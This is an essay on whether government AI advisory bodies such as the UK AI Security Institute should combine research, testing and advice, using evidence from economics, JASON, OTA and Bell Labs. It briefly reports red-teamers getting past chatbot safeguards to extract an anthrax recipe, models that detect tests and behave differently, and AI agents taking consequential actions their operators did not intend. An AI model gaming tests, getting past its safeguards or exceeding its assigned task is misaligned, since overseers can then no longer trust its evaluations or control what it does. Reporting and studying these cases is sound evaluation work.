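# Should government bodies that advise on AI also do research and run operations?

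## Research, advice and operations in government AI bodies

Since 2023, several governments have set up technical bodies to examine the most capable AI systems and keep ministers informed about them. The best known is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its staff test new models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, often before their public release. They also do their own research and brief ministers, including the prime minister. The United States, Japan, Canada, Singapore and the European Union have bodies that do some of this work, though their combinations of tasks and their legal status vary.

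It is not obvious that one organisation should do the testing, research and advice, since a government could give each to a separate body. Governments use words such as "research" and "evaluation" loosely, so discussing whether to separate the work requires a fixed name for each kind.

### The kinds of work

An *advisory mission* is the task of giving ministers and officials evidence and judgement for the decisions they take. British ministers describe AISI's role mainly as advisory. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in April 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, said the institute's role was to build an evidence base on AI risks and so inform the government's decisions (Narayan, 2026).

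*Fundamental research* aims to explain how AI systems behave, or how people can make them safe, without a particular decision or product in view. *Applied research* aims to meet a known practical need, such as a better test for a particular danger. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which created the AI Safety Institute, planned for both. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), DSIT's founding policy paper, listed possible projects of each kind. One dealt with evaluators underestimating what a system can do, which is applied research because evaluators need more accurate tests. Another was to study how new abilities emerge in models, including the effects of training them on synthetic data. That is fundamental research because the results might inform many decisions but were not meant for any particular one.

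Applied and fundamental research differ in purpose, and the same experiment can count as either. To learn why testers keep underestimating a model, someone may have to find out something general about how models behave. The distinction is still worth keeping because applied work, unlike fundamental work, usually has a customer asking when it will be ready.

An *operational mission* is recurring work with direct effects outside the body. The clearest example is running a public service. GOV.UK One Login, a system for signing in to British government services, had around twelve million accounts when DSIT (2026) published its last annual report. If its staff stopped work, people would notice within the hour. Responding to incidents and routinely testing models before release are also operational.

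*Regulatory power* is legal authority to demand information, set binding rules, or block or punish conduct. It is different from operations, though the two are easy to confuse. A body can test every important model on the market without being able to force a company to hand one over. AISI is roughly in that position. It sees unreleased models through access agreements it has negotiated with the major developers.

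### Where an evaluation fits

These definitions do not fit neatly with AISI's best-known work, the *pre-deployment evaluation*, which tests a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before its public release. The developer gives testers access to the model. The testers set it tasks that could do harm if a malicious user set them, such as breaking into a computer network, or they try to get past the safeguards that should make it refuse. They then report what they found. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the record of a June 2026 House of Lords debate, AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable before their release, and the government used that access to identify risks in advance.

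Testing AI models can be research, an operation or advice, depending on the stage. If nobody yet knows how to measure a model's ability to carry out a long cyberattack, devising the measurement is applied research, and it may fail. Once the method works and a team runs it on every new release, the testing is an operation, and its timetable depends on when companies release their models. The result becomes advice when it goes to a minister who has to make a decision.

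One of AISI's findings passed through all of these stages. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in September 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most recent models had substantially exceeded that trend. (Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.) Somebody had to work out how to measure the length of a task and what "reliably" should mean, and then somebody had to repeat the measurement on one model after another, since a single test yields no trend. Somebody also had to judge that the doubling time was the figure a minister needed.

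The research, advice and operations missions differ in purpose and in how often the work recurs, but the same people may do all of it in a single month. Separating the missions is therefore harder than an organisation chart suggests, because it would divide a continuous piece of work. Separation could still be right. One body could invent tests, a second could run them and a third could interpret the results for ministers, if the methods and findings remained usable after being handed over. Much of the case for combining the missions depends on how much is lost in those handovers, which is an empirical question.

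Testing AI agents can also have unintended effects. In the same statement, Narayan described several cases from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents carrying out assigned tasks took consequential actions their operators had not intended. AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the organisations that reported such incidents. Running powerful agents to study them is more hazardous than just collecting evidence, which is one reason to count routine evaluation as an operation.

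### From taskforce to institute

The UK body began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million. (A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses.) *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), a comparative survey of the new bodies, reports that the idea of an AI safety institute is usually credited to this British initiative. The government renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023. In November, when Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, ministers turned it into AISI.

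The body's job changed along with its name. The government had announced the April taskforce as a way to help the UK "build and adopt" a new generation of safe AI. By November DSIT gave the institute three core functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, driving foundational safety research, and sharing information among governments, companies, academics and the public. The list did not include building models or getting public services to use them, the two tasks that would have given the institute the most obvious stake in AI's commercial success. The comparison suggests that the institute dropped both tasks between spring and autumn, though it does not show why.

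DSIT also said that the institute was "not a regulator". It would not certify any system as safe or be responsible for decisions to release a model. To explain the work it did assign, DSIT said that governments had to run some tests themselves, because evaluations that touch on national security require very sensitive knowledge. It also said that a body that only ran tests would not be enough, because evaluations might have fundamental limits as a way of assessing risk. This second reason is an early version of the argument for having one body do both research and operations.

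Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the renaming at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. OECD's *AI Security Institute* (2026), an entry in a database of national AI policies, dates the change to January 2025 and treats it as a broadening of the mandate. The minister's letter is the better authority on the date. "Broadening" is also doubtful, because the 2023 plan already covered cybercrime and biological and chemical misuse. That plan also included societal impacts, such as biased outputs and systemic discrimination, which were missing when Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, listed the institute's subjects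 for the House of Lords eight months after the renaming. Some of the work on societal impacts continues, since AISI still studies how AI might influence people's views. The renaming changed which risks the institute focuses on, but not its mixture of testing, research and advice.

### Who holds AISI now

AISI was part of DSIT until the summer of 2026, when Andy Burnham abolished the department in his first week as prime minister. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reports that the culture department took the government's AI incubator, the business department took AI adoption and preparedness, and a new unit around Number 10 took AISI. A government press release of 24 July, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, gives AISI's new home as the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which joins Number 10 to the core functions of the Cabinet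 Office. By November, the AI Security Institute's GOV.UK page described it as part of the Cabinet Office, but the institute's own website still places it in DSIT.

The same office also houses a new AI Taskforce, which leads on AI adoption across the public sector, a task that AISI seems to have given up in 2023. The two bodies are distinct but share at least one senior figure, Jade Leung, who is vice-chair of AISI and a security adviser to the taskforce.

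The move brought AISI closer to the prime minister without making it a regulator or a body at arm's length from ministers. Whitehall does treat some advisers who need distance as functionally independent of their department. In its last annual report, DSIT identified two parts of the department as having this status, but AISI was not one of them. They were the Government Office for Science, which advises the government on scientific matters under the chief scientific adviser, and a council on regulatory reform.

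### The other bodies

The US institute dates from the same month as the British one and is part of the Commerce Department. It has since changed its name twice, first to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then, in 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It had no permanent head for much of 2026.

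Japan set up its institute in February 2024 under its Council for Science, Technology and Innovation. The institute's listed activities are evaluations and developing standards. Singapore repurposed the Digital Trust Centre. Canada announced money for an institute in April 2024. The EU AI Office differs from the others because it enforces a law, the EU's AI Act, as well as evaluating models.

The British and American budgets in the table are for 2026. The other entries come from the 2024 survey by Araujo and colleagues, and some of those bodies have probably changed since.

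| Body | Missions | Legal status | Parent | Budget and staff | Source of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AISI | Advice, fundamental and applied research, operations | Unit of central government, no regulatory power | Cabinet Office (DSIT until July 2026) | £66 million a year; over 100 technical staff (2026) | AI Security Institute |
| US: CAISSI | Operations (model testing), applied research, standards | Division of a federal department, no regulatory power | Commerce Department | $10 million a year (2026); around a dozen staff (2024) | ABC News; Araujo and colleagues |
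| Japan: AISI | Evaluations, standards | Government institute, no regulatory power | Council for Science, Technology and Innovation | Funding unclear (2024) | Araujo and colleagues |
| Canada: AISI | Evaluations | Government institute | Federal government | C$50 million (announced 2024) | Araujo and colleagues |
| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | Research | Existing government body with a new role | Designated by the Infocomm Media Development Authority | $37 million set-up funding (2022) | Araujo and colleagues |
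| EU: AI Office | Regulation, codes of practice, evaluations | Regulator under the AI Act | European Commission | €46.5 million set-up funding (2024) | Araujo and colleagues |

The sums are hard to compare because some are annual and others are one-off, but AISI's budget for a single year is larger than everything Canada announced in 2024. AISI is also the only one of the six bodies with a clear record of combining advice, both kinds of research and routine testing on a large scale. Evidence about the effects of combining these roles will therefore have to come disproportionately from Britain, or from older institutions in other fields.

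### What the first institutes shared, and what has changed

Araujo and colleagues treated the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" with a common design. All three were technical bodies inside government, with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They found that each institute had three core functions: research, standards and cooperation (acting as a go-between for governments, industry and society). Model evaluations were central to the institutes' work and drew on all three functions.

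That finding needs some care because the survey counts testing as well as foundational work as "research". Araujo and colleagues' overview of what each body did lists research as an activity for the UK but not for the United States or Japan, whose entries were evaluations and standards. The first institutes clearly had evaluation in common. Whether they also had research in common depends on how much of their evaluation work developed new methods and how much repeated existing ones. Advice to the home government is not one of the three functions, though British ministers mention it first when they explain what AISI is for.

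The British government's position on regulatory power for AISI has hardly changed. When a member of the Lords asked in October 2025 whether AISI would acquire binding regulatory functions, Lloyd replied for the government that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. In November 2026 the government was still asking companies to cooperate. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that Burnham called on developers to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

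The UK institute's funding has grown considerably since 2024, while the American institute's has not changed. The 2024 survey listed £100 million for the UK institute for the whole period to 2030 and $10 million for the American one for 2024–25. The UK's AI Security Institute now reports £66 million every financial year and can award more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers. In October 2026 the Treasury promised an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, but its *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for the money, so it cannot simply be added to the annual budget.

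AISI's work has grown in operations, standards and advice. It had tested more than 30 advanced models by the time of DSIT's last annual report. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) explains that in October 2026 AISI was also working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how the country should respond to incidents involving AI agents. That work is still planning, but AISI is a likely candidate to help carry out a plan it helps to write. The government has also promised that AISI will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote directly to the prime minister about the growing risks from AI, and Burnham had the letter published the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls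 for global action* (2026), the institute believes that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

A judgement of that kind draws on research, since only someone who has studied the safety methods can tell how far they would extend. It probably also draws on the routine testing, which gives AISI's staff first-hand knowledge of the newest models. But both take up the advisers' time, and the testing depends on the goodwill of the companies whose products the advice concerns. Whether a body that advises ministers on AI should do research is a separate question from whether it should run operations, since a government could give its adviser a laboratory without a testing service, or the reverse.

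## Does good advice require in-house research?

The case for giving an adviser its own researchers has four premises:

1. Advice on a fast-moving technology needs experts whose knowledge is current.
2. Part of that knowledge comes only from doing research.
3. People who have it will join a government body only if they can keep doing research there.
4. Governments cannot reliably borrow it from universities, contractors or companies.

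The case for in-house research does not need all four claims to be true. If experts refuse to work anywhere that does no research, a government has to let them do research, even if they would learn just as much by reading. If doing research is the only way to keep up, an adviser's staff have to do it, even if they would rather not. But the case fails if a government can borrow expertise from outside, since a minister could then get the same judgement from a university.

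### How fast knowledge of AI goes out of date

The AI Security Institute has compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. On cyber tasks, two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. So if a minister learns that a closed model can help someone break into a network, anyone may be able to download a model that does the same only half a year later. An adviser a year behind would be warning the minister about abilities that were already public.

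Ministers may also want an answer within days. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos but held it back from the public, fearing it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI released its findings on the model six days later, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Probably no one could have designed the tests from scratch in that time. One AISI exercise is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours. Recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed it much faster.

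Test scores also need interpreting. AISI's researchers study whether models detect tests and change their behaviour in response. If they do, a reassuring score might mean that the model is safe, or that it behaved well because it detected the test. An adviser who knew only the score would have no reason to ask which explanation was correct.

This makes the first premise plausible for advice about what the newest models can do and how far anyone can trust their safeguards. Ministers also ask about subjects such as jobs, copyright and what the health service should buy. An economist or a lawyer may be the better adviser on those, and neither needs experience of trying to break a chatbot's safeguards. The rest of the argument therefore applies to technical advisers, and doesn't show that everyone who advises on AI should work in a research lab.

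### What people learn by doing research

Most people who keep up with science do so by reading rather than by doing research. The standard argument that reading is not enough comes from two business scholars, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal. Their paper *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) uses that term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm's people already know. Part of their evidence came from psychology. For example, students who had already learned the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than students who started with LISP, partly because they already understood what the concepts were for.

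Their formal model, from a 1989 paper called *Innovation and Learning*, treats research as having two products. One is new knowledge. The other is a better ability to use everybody else's. In simplified form:

*z* = *M* + *γ*(*θR* + *T*)

Here *z* is the technical knowledge a firm gains, *M* is its own research, *R* is its rivals' research, *θ* is the share of *R* that leaks out, and *T* is knowledge from outside the industry, such as university science. Absorptive capacity, *γ*, is a number between zero and one that rises with *M*. If a subject is hard to learn, *γ* stays low for a firm that does little research of its own, and the firm gains little even when *T* is very large. If outsiders can learn the subject easily, however, the firm can learn it just by reading, and its own research makes no difference to *γ*.

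The model predicts that firms will spend more on research where the outside knowledge they need is harder to absorb. Cohen and Levinthal tested this on 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturing firms, using research spending from 1975 to 1977 and a survey in which laboratory managers rated how relevant each science was to progress in their industry. They assumed that basic sciences such as physics are harder for a firm to use than applied ones such as metallurgy, because nobody has tailored the results to its needs. In one version of the analysis, each extra point of relevance on a seven-point scale was associated with research spending that was higher by 0.19 per cent of sales for a basic science and lower by 0.08 per cent for an applied one. Computer science counted as applied, but its effect on spending resembled that of some of the basic sciences. Their explanation was that the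 field moved so fast that firms needed to do more research of their own to follow it, which is presumably true of AI now.

This is decent evidence that firms behave as if research helps them learn, but weaker evidence that it does, because the study measured what firms spent and inferred the reason. Nobody checked whether the firms that did more research understood outside science better or made better decisions. Research is also not the only way to learn, according to Cohen and Levinthal, who count manufacturing experience and advanced technical training as other sources of absorptive capacity. An AI adviser might learn from running tests on new models as a firm learns from manufacturing.

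In *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* (1990), the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg came to a similar view by asking why a company would pay for basic research when its rivals can read the results. He gave several reasons. Large, secure firms can wait a long time for a return. Some basic discoveries, including a few that won Nobel prizes, came by accident out of applied work. Basic research can also show a government buyer that a contractor is competent. The most important reason for an adviser is that taking part in a research community may be the best way to stay in touch with it. That seems right, since scientists share unfinished work more readily with colleagues who have something to offer in return. But Rosenberg relied on historical examples, which can't show how much a non-participant would miss.

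American companies have since shifted away from research. *A theory of the US innovation ecosystem* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) reports that research, as opposed to development, fell from 28 per cent of corporate R&D in 1985 to less than 20 per cent in 2015. Over roughly the same decades, corporate patents came to cite more outside science and less of the companies' own. If firms had to do research to use it, these two trends should not have occurred together. The history of the first corporate laboratories also fits the theory poorly. *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues) points out that they appeared in the 1920s, when American universities were behind the world frontier. Companies had less university science to absorb, so absorbing it was probably not their main motive for setting up laboratories.

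Other work by the same group gives more support to the second premise. In *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023) used changes in federal agencies' research budgets caused by the political make-up of congressional subcommittees. Those changes had little to do with the firms, which makes it easier to tell cause from coincidence. Established firms responded little or not at all to advances in abstract knowledge, but university science did affect them when it arrived as an invention or a trained person. In Arora, Belenzon and Dionisi's *First-Mover Advantage and the Private Value of Public Science*, firms that took part in research were markedly more likely to be the first to use a new piece of public science.

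This evidence suggests that an organisation can rely on other people's research if it hires people with research training and can tolerate being late. Companies often can, but a technical adviser on AI mostly can't, for the reasons above. I would state the second premise more weakly than its supporters do. Research is probably the best way for an adviser to avoid being late, but there is little evidence that it is the only way.

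Cohen and Levinthal also argue that one well-informed person is not enough. A "gatekeeper" who follows the field and reports back can only pass on what colleagues know enough to understand, so a ministry with one brilliant scientific adviser and no other technical staff may still absorb very little. They also describe "lockout", in which an organisation that stops investing in a fast-moving field loses the ability to notice what it is missing, and so sees no reason to start again. A government that closed its AI research team to save money might not realise for some time what it had lost.

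### Will experts come without research?

It is hard to measure how much scientists value research, because the most able tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. Comparing one scientist with another can therefore make it look as if scientists give up no pay for freedom. The economist Scott Stern avoided this problem in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by comparing job offers made to the same person, so differences in ability between scientists did not distort the comparison. He used data on postdoctoral biologists who had received several offers before choosing one.

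When Stern compared job offers made to the same scientist, the jobs with more scientific freedom paid less. Jobs that let scientists publish paid roughly a fifth to a quarter less. The pattern held when Stern left out university jobs, but it depended on comparing offers to the same person. So these scientists valued research, and employers who allowed it could hire them for less.

The pay gap in AI is much larger than that. AISI's staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, and The New York Times reports that many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies. Someone who turns down a £1 million offer to earn £145,000 takes a pay cut of more than 85 per cent. If AI researchers resembled Stern's biologists, the freedom to publish would explain only a small part of that cut. The companies also employ researchers, so AI scientists can do research without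 joining AISI.

Other attractions must account for the rest. Some staff described their time at AISI to the newspaper as a government "tour of duty". On its *Careers* page, AISI promises early access to unreleased models, work with national security experts, chances to publish, and freedom to pursue "research bets without product pressure". It also says it wants people who drop work that doesn't affect decisions. This is an unusual thing to tell scientists, and it suggests that AISI is recruiting people who want to influence governments and expect to do research along the way.

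AISI had to change how it hired as well as what it offered. In the AI industry, a candidate can go from application to starting work in about a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). Civil service law normally requires fair and open competition, which takes much longer. From 2024 the commission, which regulates civil service hiring, let AISI appoint some specialists outside that process if they passed several technical and behavioural interviews. These appointments are usually for a fixed period. The commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists a 24-month term for the institute's head of testing.

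Short terms probably make research more important to recruits. Somebody who expects to return to a company or a university in two years needs to maintain their reputation, usually by publishing. But short terms also weaken the learning argument. Cohen and Levinthal doubted that firms could just hire absorptive capacity, because newcomers take a long time to learn how an organisation works and what it needs. A researcher who spends six months learning what ministers find useful takes that knowledge with them when they leave after two years.

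AISI's leadership has changed a good deal. In May 2026 its interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly a senior AI official at the intelligence agency GCHQ. Its permanent director is now Henry de Zoete, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. The careers page lists Geoffrey Irving as former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as former research director. The current research directors include Pawan Mudigonda, who came from Google DeepMind, so the institute can still attract people from the leading companies. These changes are little evidence of how long ordinary researchers stay.

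The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI* notice offered a salary of £100,000 to £162,500 for a job that did not obviously need a research scientist. Its *Chief Research Officer* advertisement, however, asked for a significant body of original research in frontier AI, and made the same person one of the government's main sources of technical advice to ministers. The institute evidently believed that research and advice belong together. The third premise is likely to be true of candidates for that post, who have spent their careers doing research. It is less convincing for the engineers who build and run tests, some of whom might be content with difficult work and early access to models.

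### Borrowing expertise instead

A government can get research-based judgement without a research staff by consulting people who do their research elsewhere. The best-known American example is JASON, a group of a few dozen academics that has advised the US government since 1960, mainly on defence. Its members were at first mostly physicists. The group chooses its own new members, and all members keep their university posts and hold security clearances. They meet for several weeks each summer to work on questions from government sponsors.

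JASON's members do research for the rest of the year, so the group shows that somebody else can house and pay for advisers' research, but not that advisers can manage without it. The arrangement worked well when the government needed to know how long the plutonium cores of American nuclear weapons would last. Scientists at the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories did the experiments. JASON reviewed them in 2006 and agreed that most types of core would last for a century or more, much longer than planners had assumed. When the government asked about ageing again in 2019, JASON replied that the laboratories had not given the subject enough priority over the previous decade. JASON had no laboratory of its own, so it could only urge them to restart the work.

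JASON also advised the Pentagon on AI in a 2017 report, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence Relevant to DoD*, which described artificial general intelligence as an area whose visibility was out of proportion to its size or success. That judgement has aged badly, but plenty of AI researchers would have agreed with it at the time, so it is weak evidence against part-time advisers in particular. The group's dependence on its sponsors is a more practical weakness. In 2019 the Defense Department chose not to renew the contract through which JASON worked, and the group survived because the Energy Department's nuclear security agency took over as sponsor.

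The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) served Congress, which created it in 1972 and closed it in 1995. At its largest it had about 200 staff. Its analysts, many of whom had doctorates, wrote reports but ran no laboratories. For each study they assembled a panel of outside experts and interested parties, paid contractors to write background papers, and sent drafts to many reviewers. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw the work.

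This could produce firm and unwelcome judgements. In 1984 OTA published *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, by the physicist and future defense secretary Ashton Carter. Carter concluded that the prospect of a near-perfect shield against Soviet missiles was too remote to base policy on. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, but OTA sent it to outside reviewers and then stood by it. Outside expertise was enough here because the physics was well understood and many independent physicists could check it.

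OTA's weakness was its slow pace. A full assessment often took a year and a half or more, and members of Congress complained that some reports arrived after the decisions they were meant to inform. A new Republican majority ended its funding in 1995, partly to save money and partly because some members thought it favoured Democrats. A laboratory would not have saved money or changed those members' minds. It might have helped OTA give faster advice if the staff had already been working on the right subject, as AISI's were when Mythos appeared, but Congress asked about subjects as different as polygraphs and acid rain, and no laboratory could have covered them all.

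Japan tried something closer to the borrowing model for AI itself. In a June 2024 overview of its work, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2024) said that "AISI is not an R&D organization." Its job was to survey AI safety, examine evaluation methods, prepare standards and bring together what industry and academia knew. The institute repeated in slides that December that it was not an R&D organization. Research came from partners. One of them, the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, does research and development on safety evaluation technology and contributes software tools and research articles, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025).

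The July 2026 overview by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) no longer includes the disclaimer, and the institute now has an "Evaluation & Research Team". This may not reflect a large change in its work. Its English documents describe what seems to be the same task as "conducting surveys" in 2024, "conducting research" in 2025 and "investigating" in 2026, which may be three translations of one Japanese phrase. Four national research institutes are still partners for joint studies. The new team suggests that the institute wanted at least some research capacity of its own, but it has kept most of its arrangements for borrowing capacity from other institutes.

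The output of Japan's institute fits that design. The 2026 overview lists guides to evaluation, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and data quality, a map of AI safety activities, and an annual report on AI safety in Japan. These can help a company learn how to test its system, but they are a different kind of advice from AISI's finding that a particular unreleased model can carry out a particular attack. Japan's institute may never have wanted to give advice of that second kind, so its record is poor evidence that it tried and failed. Its record does show that a body can write standards and guidance while most of the research happens elsewhere.

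Britain might have been able to borrow outside expertise too, since it already had the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. When an MP asked how that institute differed from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the minister replied that AISI researches the risks of advanced AI and develops ways of reducing them (Clark 2025, *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*). That description doesn't rule out a university doing the work. In practice, AISI differs because its staff work with unreleased models and national security officials every week. A government could arrange clearances and access for academics, as the United States did for JASON, but it would struggle to get the academics themselves within days during term.

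AI companies have the most current knowledge, but they also have the largest stake in the advice. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded AISI, told The New York Times, "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework." Commercial testing firms have less of a stake, but a government still needs someone who can judge whether a contractor's test was any good. Contract research centres that work mainly for one government sponsor are closer to an in-house staff and have a long record.

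Borrowing outside expertise therefore works when the question can wait, the experts can see the evidence they need, and someone else pays for the research that sustains their field. The question of how plutonium ages met those conditions in 2006. Much of the work was secret, but JASON's members had clearances. A question about the abilities of a model that a company will release next week cannot wait, and outside experts often cannot see the evidence they need to answer it. The fourth premise is strong for questions like this, but much weaker for slower questions about AI, such as the long-run prospects of a safety method.

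### Fundamental research or only applied?

So far the argument supports doing some kind of research, but many of its supporters want more than that. Cohen and Levinthal's figures cover all of a firm's research and development, most of which was applied. Cohen and Levinthal suggest that basic research gives a firm the background it needs to respond quickly to others' discoveries, but this is an implication of the theory that they did not test separately. AISI's own work is a better guide to which kind of research an adviser needs.

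Inspect, AISI's testing software, is the clearest example of applied research. Testers use it to define a set of tasks, run a model through them, and score and record the results. This matters for advice because ministers usually want to know whether models are getting more dangerous, and a trend is hard to interpret if the testers changed their method along the way. AISI released Inspect publicly, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. British advisers can therefore rerun other people's tests more easily. Building Inspect required good engineers who understood evaluation, but no new theory of how models work.

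The safeguards work is also applied, and it leads most directly from experiment to advice. The New York Times watched four of AISI's experts use thousands of automated prompts to extract a recipe for anthrax from a chatbot. AISI's red team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours, and AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. The companies then try to fix the flaws. The general conclusion, which is the useful one for a minister, is that no developer's assurance that its model will refuse dangerous requests should be taken on trust. An adviser who had only read the developers' own reports probably could not have said this with confidence.

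The persuasion experiments are harder to classify. Hackenburg and colleagues, including AISI researchers, published them in *Science* in December 2025 as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. The team measured how much nearly 77,000 British adults changed their opinions after talking with AI models about political issues. Extra training for persuasion and better instructions made more difference than model size or tailoring arguments to the individual. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

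This study was good science, and AI Security Institute staff feature it among their main work. It could also inform policy, because if a small model can become persuasive through cheap extra training, rules that apply only to the largest models will miss part of the problem. But no minister has pointed to a decision that changed because of the study, and a university team could have run much of it, since it did not depend on secret information.

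Alignment research, which asks how to make AI systems reliably behave as people intend, comes closest to fundamental research. It probably improves advice indirectly. If a model can detect when it is being tested, every pre-deployment evaluation becomes less informative, and an adviser needs to know by how much. AISI's warning to the prime minister in November 2026 about the limits of current safety methods probably drew on this kind of understanding, which a tester who only runs established exercises might not have.

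That is a reason to have some people who understand fundamental alignment research, but it doesn't mean AISI must do most of it. Through its grant programme, the Alignment Project, the institute has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 outside teams, which can spend years on a problem without a minister waiting for the answer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri are wary of AISI becoming a research funder, because they regard its technical staff as its most critical asset and fear overstretching them. But staff may spend less time on grants than they would on doing all the work themselves, provided that enough of them are active in the field to judge the results. Cohen and Levinthal similarly argued that companies that join shared research ventures have to pay for more than the subscription, because each also has to employ people who can use the results.

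Employing such people does not guarantee that anyone hears from them. In September 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting, which the committee needed for its inquiry into AI and the workforce. AISI then offered a date during a parliamentary recess. The committee went without expertise that AISI had, although Members of Parliament are not AISI's main audience and the delay may have had an ordinary cause.

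## What research gains from contact with operations

The main argument for having an advisory body's researchers work alongside the people who test new AI models is that research improves through contact with its users. Users run into difficulties that researchers would not have thought of, so researchers who know the users get better problems to work on. Users also notice quickly when a result is wrong. And a good result gets used sooner if the people who need it already know and trust the people who produced it.

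Researchers may be able to get these benefits without running the operation, by seeing its records and talking to its staff. The best-known evidence on whether that is enough comes from an American telephone company, the Apollo programme and wartime Britain.

### Bell Labs and the telephone network

Bell Telephone Laboratories was the research and development arm of AT&T, which had a monopoly over most of the American telephone system. It existed in that form from 1925 until the monopoly was broken up on 1 January 1984. AT&T also owned Western Electric, which made its equipment, so one company owned the laboratory, the manufacturer and the network.

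Running the telephone network meant solving problems that nobody had faced before. *What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation* (Gertner, 2026) gives examples: how to carry a call from New York to London, how to carry a million of them a day and bill for them, and how to sheathe an undersea cable so that worms would not chew through it. Arno Penzias, one of the Labs' Nobel laureates, called it "a problem-rich environment".

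Mervin Kelly, the physicist who ran the Labs for most of the 1950s, explained how they were organised in a 1950 lecture to the Royal Society in London. *Mervin Joe Kelly*, a memoir by his colleague Pierce (1975), quotes his descriptions at length. Research and "fundamental development" had no schedule and were meant to build up a stock of new knowledge. Systems engineers, about a tenth of the technical staff, decided which new systems the network needed and whether anyone yet knew enough to build them. Development engineers then designed those systems on a tight schedule, going from a laboratory model to a field-tested prototype and then to a design that Western Electric could manufacture.

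The systems engineers at Bell Labs did much to connect research with operations. They came from research, development and operations, knew the telephone plant well, and kept in touch with the engineers who ran it. Bell Labs also put branch laboratories in Western Electric's factories, so that the people finishing a design worked next to the people who would make it.

The Labs kept basic research separate from this work. Kelly thought that in industry it needed "complete segregation into a single organizational unit", with at most closely related applied research beside it. When the Labs planned the Nike anti-aircraft missile, a systems study found a gap in what was known about radar, and the project did not start until researchers had filled it. Kelly knew of military projects that had mixed research with development, probably to save time, and thought they had lost time instead.

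This is a manager's account of his own organisation, and the handovers were more casual in practice. But it makes Bell Labs a poor example of why researchers should share the operating work, because its researchers had contact with the network largely through other people.

The transistor is the most famous result. A telephone signal fades with distance, so long lines needed amplifiers, which at the time used vacuum tubes. Kelly had spent years improving the tubes, and his group raised the life of one kind from 1,000 hours to 80,000, about nine years. As director of research from 1936, he encouraged his physicists to look for something better. William Shockley, who shared a Nobel prize for the transistor, later attributed his idea for such a device to Kelly's push for devices that the telephone business could use and to new theory about how copper oxide conducts current in one direction.

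Bell Labs physicists made the first transistor in December 1947. Kelly immediately set up a separate group near the researchers to work out what designers would need to know, so that the researchers could continue their research. Transistors went into hearing aids first, then into military equipment and the telephone network. Early ones used germanium, a rare metal that works poorly at high temperatures. In March 1955 Morris Tanenbaum, a researcher at the Labs, got a new silicon transistor to work, using material that the metallurgists had prepared specially. He wrote in a notebook that it should be "a cinch to make". A university physicist might not have thought to record how easy the transistor would be to manufacture.

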